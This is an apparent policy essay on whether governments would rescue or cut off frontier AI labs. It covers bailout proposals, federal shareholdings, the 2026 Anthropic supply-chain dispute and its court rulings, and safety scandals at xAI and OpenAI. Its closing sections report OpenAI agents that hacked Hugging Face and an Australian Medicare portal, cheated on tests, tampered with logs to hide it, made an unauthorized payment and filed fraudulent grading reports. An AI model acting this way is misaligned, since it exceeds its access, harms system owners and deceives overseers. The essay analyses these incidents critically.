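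Lenders' behavior would be better evidence than any of these arguments. If lenders expected a rescue, a lab's bonds would pay less interest than its finances justified, and they should have fallen in price when Sacks ruled out a bailout. Credit-rating agencies might also give the lab a better grade because of likely government help. Leicht argues from incentives and Warren from OpenAI's requests, so neither shows what lenders believe. Friar's remarks suggest that in 2025 lenders did not expect a full rescue, since an explicit guarantee could make borrowing much cheaper only if lenders thought they might lose money without one. Anthropic warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, but that leaves open whether the government would step in.

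### Laws and proposals in 2026

Critics have called many measures "bailouts" since the backstop episode, but some have progressed much further than others.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Supporters' case |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for infrastructure | Law since December 3 | Cheaper power, more jobs, and data centers to lead in AI |
| Limits on liability for cyber incidents | Recommended by the White House in November | Existing rules are out of date |
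| Federal shareholdings in AI labs | Proposed | The public should share in the profits |
| A promise by Congress not to rescue AI firms | Proposed | Rescues encourage reckless spending |

The permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176. It cuts the time limit for suing over a federal environmental review from six years to 150 days, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Only people who commented during the public consultation can sue. A court that finds a flaw can send the review back for correction but can no longer cancel the project's approval.

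The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) promoted the law as a source of faster permits, lower costs and more jobs. *Permitting the AI Bubble* (Johnson, 2026) attacks an earlier letter in which supporters of permitting reform also argued that American companies needed data centers "to lead in artificial intelligence." *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that business groups, many unions, and both the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries backed the bill. Environmental groups opposed it, and *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway'* (Chow, 2026) describes their fear that it would help companies build gas-powered data centers.

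In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, published in The Nation a week before the House vote, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argued that the bill was a covert bailout. They took the term from the law professor Cheryl Block, who distinguished overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, from covert ones, such as looser rules, tax relief and protection from competition. They conceded that the bill didn't explicitly charge taxpayers for a rescue, but thought it didn't have to do so to be a bailout.

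This uses the word too broadly. The law helps wind farms and pipelines as well as data centers, and some of its provisions aim to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. The law also does nothing about a lab's existing debts, so a company that couldn't pay for computing power it had already ordered would gain little from permission to build more.

But the law may make support harder to withdraw. Geman notes that it protects permits already issued, which Democrats and renewable energy companies wanted because the Trump administration had obstructed wind and solar projects. If that protection also covers data centers, officials could not easily punish a careless lab by revoking its permits.

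Two other measures that Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer describe are more troubling for the promise of no bailout. In the summer of 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission effectively exempted some data-center debt from important rules. They warn that this will make risky debt easier to package and sell throughout the financial system. If pension funds and insurers end up holding it, a lab's failure would hurt many more people, who would all have a reason to ask for a rescue. The White House's proposed limits on liability for cyber incidents would reduce what a lab has to pay after an attack involving its models. That would be a clear case of moral hazard, although it might also encourage companies to report incidents they would otherwise hide.

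AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that a bailout of the industry has already started. It cites tax credits, export deals, government purchases of AI, and federal backing for a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft's data centers. These are subsidies, but most of them went to a growing industry rather than to a company about to collapse. The disagreement over what counts as a bailout is itself a problem. Sacks never defined what he was ruling out, so officials could give a struggling lab a great deal of help and still deny that they had broken the promise. Schelling found the same flaw in the Marshall Plan's promise of extra aid for good policies.

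### Public shareholdings

In June 2026, Trump confirmed that officials were considering taking stakes in the leading AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) summarizes reporting that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to finance a fund that gave Americans part of the industry's profits. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reported a version in which each leading company would hand over a 5 percent stake. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 50 percent, and Trump said that his and Sanders's economic ideas "aren't that far apart."

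Nusca (2026) reports in *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies* that Trump defended the plan for government stakes in AI companies by saying people would benefit from AI's success and so "like it better." Sacks, by then out of office, warned that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way. In November, when the stakes were still only a prospect, Kyrylenko (2026) objected in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that they would concentrate more power in Washington. But the government has already made similar deals elsewhere. In May the Commerce Department agreed to give about $2 billion to nine companies in the quantum computing market in exchange for shares.

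A stake would give the government a financial reason to be lenient with a lab. Open Markets put OpenAI's value at $840 billion in early 2026, so a 5 percent stake would have been worth $42 billion. If withdrawing support reduced the company's value by a quarter, the public would lose $10.5 billion on that stake, or $105 billion on a 50 percent stake.

In the earlier model, officials gained 7 from withdrawing support and lost only 6 when substitutes could replace 70 percent of the lab's work. A stake that added slightly more than 1 to that loss would make them back down. Even a small stake might do this, because officials would have to explain to voters why they had shrunk a dividend the government had promised.

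Equal stakes in every lab would do less to protect any one of them. If OpenAI's competitors gained half the value it lost, and the government owned 5 percent of them too, the public's loss would fall from $10.5 billion to $5.25 billion. But a safety rule that slowed the whole industry would reduce the value of all the government's shares. The version that Altman reportedly floated would therefore protect the industry from regulation more than it would OpenAI from punishment. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the labs may want this protection from regulation, as well as protection from Chinese competition and weak profits.

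Ownership can also give the government new ways to discipline a lab. A shareholder with enough votes can demand information, block a reckless plan or replace the chief executive without cutting off a supplier the military needs. Sanders's 50 percent might give the government that power if the shares carried full voting rights. A donated 5 percent almost certainly would not, but it would still give officials a reason to protect the lab's share price.

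It would also make a bailout harder to refuse, because the public would be one of Altman's investors and would share their losses.

### Ruling out a rescue in advance

AI Now Institute's *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail* recommends that Congress send a clear message, before any lab is in trouble, that there will be no federal rescue. Open Markets argues that bailouts undermine trust in democratic institutions and encourage the kind of risk-taking that leads to worse crises later.

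A promise of no bailout would have little force on its own. Congress could make it sincerely and still change its mind once a crash threatened people's savings, just as a government that says it will never build levees may later build them. The pressure to step in would be especially strong after a disaster that met Trout's two conditions for expecting a rescue.

The political damage from a rescue may be a stronger deterrent. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, tell Democrats that they could build a lasting majority if the industry collapses, but only if they refuse to bail it out. They argue that Barack Obama's presidency suffered because voters thought it had saved the bankers and held nobody accountable. If many candidates pledged to refuse a bailout, breaking that pledge would hurt each of them politically, which would work like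 the override cost in the model. So far, though, much of the campaign comes from a small group. Gyauch-Lewis co-wrote both this article and the one in The Nation, and Scherer co-wrote the Nation article and wrote the Open Markets report.

A law would be firmer than a pledge, especially if it specified which kinds of help it banned. Congress could, for example, bar agencies from lending to a frontier lab, guaranteeing its debts or buying its shares for two years after it misses a debt payment. Outsiders could easily see whether an agency had broken such a rule. Congress could still repeal the law in a crisis, but members would have to vote for the rescue in public.

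Even then, officials could get around it by having the Pentagon pay a failing lab for several years of service in advance and call it ordinary procurement. Such payments would be difficult to ban too, because the military might really need the service. Leicht also worries that too much suspicion of bailouts could block support that benefits the whole industry, such as faster permits. Congress could keep its promise more easily if there were already a plan to keep a failed lab's models and data centers running under new owners, perhaps as a national laboratory. It could then let the company fail without losing the technology.

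## What happened when the US government cut off Anthropic in 2026?

The promise of no bailout can't be tested until a lab fails, but the government has already carried out a threat to withdraw support. In February 2026, after months of argument over how the military could use Claude, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have since ruled on different parts of the cut-off, one for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon.

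### Two limits on military use

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the history in her August ruling, mostly from undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects, and the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July 2025. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a human decision. Before March 2026, the Pentagon had recorded no concern that the company might be a supply-chain risk.

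The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

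Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The argument was therefore about who should have the final say, and officials feared that a supplier might use its say at a bad moment. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either ban.

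The January operation in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, made this fear more concrete. Afterward, media reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor, about its technology's role. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to how the military had used its tools.

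On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have given other labs a reason to ask for their own, so the Pentagon had to consider its reputation with them as well as the Anthropic contract.

### An ultimatum with two threats

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said that none of the Pentagon's many other suppliers had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He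 said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

Hegseth's deadline fit Schelling's ideas about effective threats. It required one visible act by a stated hour, so nobody could argue afterwards about whether Anthropic had complied. But the two penalties undercut each other. In the model above, excluding the company makes sense only if K, the withdrawal cost, is low, while compelling it to supply Claude makes sense only if K is high. By threatening both, Hegseth gave Anthropic a reason to wonder whether the Pentagon could manage without it.

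The government also undermined its ultimatum later, in court. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what its contract allowed, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have saved the company. Anthropic probably didn't know this when it refused, because Hegseth had told it that agreeing would be enough. But any lab that receives a similar ultimatum can now read the government's argument.

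Amodei refused in public on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it had asked for.

### The orders and the two laws

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but giving the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the changeover. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced his ban on commercial dealings between Anthropic and anyone who does business with the military, and wrote that the decision was final.

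The official justification came afterwards. Michael's four-page memorandum on the risk is dated March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. Such a finding lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. The law firm Jones Walker notes that Hegseth signed two designation letters on the same day, each under a different law. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law, in September 2025.

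| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense law from 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
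| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result by December 2026 | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 |

Congress passed the older law because it worried that suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military networks. Under both laws, the official making the designation must find in writing that the designation is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The newer law also normally entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but an agency head can delay both if the matter is urgent, as Hegseth did. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive the determination until March 19.

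### How far the government followed through

Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the AI platform it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." Within days, the Treasury had also dropped Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had issued stop-work orders. Lin found that eight civilian agencies had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. Five others, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, had taken steps to comply that she did not consider final.

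The military had more to remove, because it had used Claude in various operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). (The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.) In a memorandum in early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until the beginning of September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks. The memorandum also extended the ban to the Pentagon's contractors.

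It is unclear how much of this the Pentagon completed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But government lawyers argued to Lin that an injunction was unnecessary because agencies had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

The courts blocked part of the cutoff. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under section 3252. The injunction did not require anyone to buy Claude, and it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during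 "an active military conflict." The war thus made judges less willing to stop officials from giving up a leading supplier, although it should also make officials less willing to do so.

From April onward, then, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its supply chain, but civilian agencies could not enforce Trump's ban.

Anthropic's executives had described large losses in March, mostly from frightened customers, and the company did lose some business. Defense contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients.

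Government lawyers replied that the company had kept growing. If so, the label had done less damage than Anthropic claimed, but the threat was also weaker than Hegseth had made it sound. Lin gave the evidence of growth little weight because her injunction had shielded the company since March.

### Where the ban gave way

The phase-out was the first compromise. Hegseth called Anthropic a national security risk and, in the same post, required it to keep serving the military for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in court. The military was also relying on AI in wartime, and Fox News reported that it has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran. But any large organization needs time to replace software that its staff use every day, so the delay alone is weak evidence that officials doubted their finding.

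It is harder to explain why Michael emailed Amodei new contract language on March 4, two days after the date on his memorandum calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat." "I think we are very close here," he wrote. Anthropic received the designation letter the same day. Lin thought the record plausibly supported the idea that officials would have quietly made a deal once they had punished the company in public, but no deal followed.

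The ban weakened further in April, when Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and a project to use it for defensive cybersecurity. The company had briefed senior officials in advance and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports in the court record, the White House budget office began preparing procedures for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying it. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose designation of Anthropic under section 4713 was still in force.

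The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Her injunction may partly explain NASA's return, because it lifted the ban for civilian agencies, but it less easily explains the NSA's use of Mythos. The most likely explanation is that officials could replace Claude in most of its existing uses but had no ready replacement for Mythos in finding and fixing flaws in critical software.

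The Mythos episode suggests that the share of a lab's work that substitutes could take over (s in the model) can change within weeks. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic in February because other labs offered models that were good enough. Once Anthropic had a capability the other labs lacked, K rose, and the threat became less credible even if officials were as angry as before. A lab under threat therefore has a strong reason to release a more capable model quickly, which may be what a government worried about safety most wants to avoid.

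### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin's August 27 ruling rested first on free speech. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. She found evidence of the third in officials' statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance," and Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began dealing with the Pentagon "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press." The orders came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

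The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused without speaking out. It claimed it would have, but Lin was unconvinced. Anthropic's two bans had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and granted the company high-level clearances.

She also found that the government should have given Anthropic a hearing first, partly because the company could have corrected a basic mistake. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or switch off a model after the military has installed it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use.

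The government then shifted to arguing that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of Claude. At a hearing on July 30, its lawyers said AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not check them for tampering, according to Fortune (2026). That argument applies to every lab, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only officials' distrust set Anthropic apart. Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks by adversaries and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms.

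She also found procedural failures. Hegseth had not explained to Congress which gentler measures he had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the Pentagon's intelligence chief, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it himself.

The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose the harshest measure, a ban on all commercial activity between Anthropic and military contractors, which could have cut the company off from its chip and cloud suppliers. Officials may still be able to frighten a lab with a penalty they have no power to impose, since its customers could react before a court rules. But a lab with good lawyers and enough cash to wait for a ruling will take such a threat less seriously.

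Part of Lin's reasoning makes withdrawal harder to use as a deterrent. The government has wide freedom as a customer, and she left it free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. But she found that officials had tried to make a public example of the company, and that a public example works by deterring others. She saw this as the government using its power to govern, which courts require stronger reasons to justify. The more openly officials pursue a reputation for carrying out threats (R in the model), the more a cut-off looks like a punishment. A quiet cancellation is easier to defend but does less to deter other labs.

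Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, thought she had undervalued the military's problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he agreed that invoking national security must not end judicial review, but argued that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This fairly describes what worried the Pentagon, but it is a better argument for choosing another supplier than for stopping the Treasury from using Claude.

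### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the court noted that the company's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. Anthropic's motives did not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

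This reasoning blurs a distinction Lin had drawn. The two disputed bans were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems. Lin had also looked at a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to solve the problem. The majority answered that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, each shaped by Anthropic's training, because it could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber." The same is true of every other lab's models. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

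The majority was also more forgiving about procedure. It accepted that Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic completely instead of investigating every contractor's use of Claude. Anthropic had missed its chance to object in advance, but the Pentagon had let it respond later and rejected its arguments on June 3. Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the company then filed a second petition against that decision, which the court combined with the first. The judges concluded that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing.

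On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness," as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. Her dissent argued that "manipulate" should mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage," and that honestly enforcing published restrictions does not fit that meaning. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between giving in to the defense secretary and being branded a security threat. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, similarly criticized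 the ruling for creating more uncertainty for contractors.

The two rulings can both stand, since they interpret different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. But they give conflicting explanations of why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is plausible for the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude, because Hegseth had demanded the same term in every AI contract and, according to Axios, the other labs had accepted it. It is much less plausible for the wider measures that Lin reviewed, because the federal housing agency had no obvious reason to delete Claude over a disagreement about weapons.

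On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few for a reliable forecast, but they show that the September decision may not last.

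If it does, officials will be able to exclude a supplier without proving bad intent, even if the supplier had been open about everything it did. They might be able to use the law against a lab whose careless training had left its models liable to disrupt military systems. But the law protects the government's own information technology, so it would be hard to justify using it against a lab that hid a dangerous accident in its own data center, or whose public chatbot had helped someone attack a hospital. The government could still stop buying from such a lab, but it would need another legal basis for a wider ban.

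### What the threat was for

The administration cut off one of the country's leading AI labs while competing with China and fighting a war, so the race with China does not rule out every withdrawal of support. The administration could do this largely because it had other suppliers. Hegseth had cited them to Amodei in person, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic.

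But this is weak evidence that officials would do the same to a lab that endangered the public. The Pentagon wanted control over its own operations, which would benefit it directly and immediately. Cutting off a lab for poor safety testing would mainly lower the chance of some future disaster, a benefit spread over everyone. In the model, B would be harder to see and easier to dispute. Anger also seems to have played a large part. Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs," and a lab that had only been careless might not have provoked such anger.

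The cut-off may even have made caution look riskier for AI labs. Anthropic defended its limit on lethal autonomous warfare partly on safety grounds, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it. Thirty-eight AI workers told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. Another lab could reasonably conclude that the safest way to keep federal support was to accept the government's terms and say little in public.

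The threat did not change Anthropic's position either. The company may have suspected a bluff before February 27, especially after Hegseth talked of compelling it to keep supplying Claude, but that cannot explain why it held out afterwards. It sued in two courts, and after losing in one of them it said it remained confident in its position. Amodei had committed himself publicly in January, in an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic also said that giving up the two limits would erode its founding purpose. Government business was a small and shrinking part of its revenue.

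The Pentagon's demand was unusually hard for Anthropic to accept. The company evidently considered obeying worse than losing anything the Pentagon could take away. A lab asked to run more tests or delay a release for a month would mostly lose money and time, so it might comply with a much weaker threat than the one Anthropic resisted.

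## Have safety failures cost any lab its government support?

The Trump administration cut off Anthropic over contract terms, not because Claude had harmed anyone. Anthropic's competitors xAI and OpenAI have both had serious safety failures since the summer of 2025. As far as the public record shows, no US agency canceled, suspended or reduced its business with either company as a result. Officials may have reviewed a contract privately and decided to keep it, but other labs would learn nothing from a review they never heard about.

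### Grok and the Pentagon

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, gave antisemitic answers and praised Adolf Hitler. Days later, xAI announced a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to CBS News' *Pentagon to start using Grok as part of a $200 million contract*. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that the company had also joined the General Services Administration's schedule, a catalog from which federal agencies can buy.

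Officials had probably settled the agreement before the scandal, and stopping it at the last minute would have been awkward. But a pause would still have left the Pentagon with three leading labs, because it announced awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the same day, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). The withdrawal cost, K in the earlier model, was therefore low, so competition with China does not easily explain the decision to go ahead. Political favor does not explain it well either, because Musk was in the middle of a public break with Trump.

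That September, Senator Warren wrote to the Pentagon to question the award. Her concerns included Grok's misinformation and offensive posts, xAI's access to sensitive government data, and the possibility that Musk had improperly benefited from his time in government (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, 2025).

Grok caused a bigger scandal around the start of 2026, when people used it to make sexualized images of women and children without their consent. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren later cited a New York Times article estimating that Grok had put millions of such images on X, Musk's social network, within days. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. On January 12, days into the outcry, Hegseth announced at SpaceX that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. He said leading models would soon run on all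 the department's classified and unclassified networks, according to PBS's *Pentagon embraces Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026).

In a February letter, Senator Ossoff asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had reviewed Grok's earlier incidents before his announcement or compared Grok with other AI platforms, and how it would protect service members' data (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). A technology expert at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Common Dreams that a system unable to meet "basic safety and integrity standards" should not get access to classified data. In March, after reports that the Pentagon had decided to let xAI onto classified networks, Warren demanded information about that decision too. She warned that Grok might leak secrets to adversaries or lack critical safety controls (Perlo, 2026, *Warren demands Hegseth share information about xAI's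 access to classified networks*).

The Pentagon gave Grok more access between one letter and the next, whatever it told the senators. Officials could reasonably argue that images on X reveal little about how a model will behave on a military network, where administrators can restrict what it does. But the scandals showed that xAI had released a product without adequate control over it, and the Pentagon would be relying on the same company's testing.

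### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

OpenAI's failures came closer to the loss of control that safety researchers worry about. They involved AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, for example by browsing websites or running code. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, described the incident to a Senate subcommittee on September 30.

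Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

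*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most from May or June. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The agent had questioned several times in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. On June 26, another agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

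Even a careful lab can be surprised by a new model, so these cases alone do not prove that OpenAI was careless. But there are signs that its checks were weak. In the hospital case, an AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag the break-in as a problem. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, thinks automated graders had probably rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which would have made the agents more likely to cheat again. A government deciding whether to punish the lab would need to know whether OpenAI should have noticed this sooner.

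Members of Congress mostly asked for information and new laws. On September 9, Richard Blumenthal demanded that Altman explain how the agents had carried out the breach and hidden it (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). The next day, Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, 2026). Hawley and Chris Murphy later introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). None of these steps, as reported, targeted OpenAI's federal contracts.

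Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify at the September hearing. Declining posed little immediate risk to OpenAI's federal business, because a Senate subcommittee does not decide what the Pentagon buys.

Senators at the hearing also disagreed about whether tighter limits would help China. Gary Peters said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place," and Joni Ernst warned, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego doubted that Beijing, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its own economy. They were discussing slowing the whole industry, which would hurt the United States more than suspending one supplier, so their remarks are only weak evidence of whether they would support cutting off OpenAI.

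OpenAI said it had strengthened its security, blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and monitored them more widely for misbehavior. It also disclosed at least one later incident much faster. On October 6, a model that graded other models tried to upload fraudulent reports, and the public knew about it within ten days. One quick disclosure is limited evidence, because OpenAI may not yet have found other incidents from the same period. Still, the company made these changes without any visible threat to its contracts, while facing pressure from senators, journalists and a lawsuit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which sued over the Hugging Face breach, wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

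### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

Early on June 19, Australian time, one of OpenAI's agents also hacked into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The company had asked the agent to research medical spending. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, but the company did not tell the responsible agency, Services Australia, until September 10, 83 days after it happened.

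OpenAI emailed its warning to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. On November 10, two months after OpenAI's email, his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalize labs that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one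 to consider changing criminal law, possibly by creating an offense for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

The new rules would apply to every frontier lab that wants to operate in Australia. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the June breach broke any existing Australian law. When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges for that reason, he did not answer directly.

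Australia came closest to reconsidering a lab's support when the breach led it to scrutinize data center approvals more closely, as The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported in September. But this fell short of refusing approval, and the measures announced in November did not cancel any of OpenAI's business with the government.

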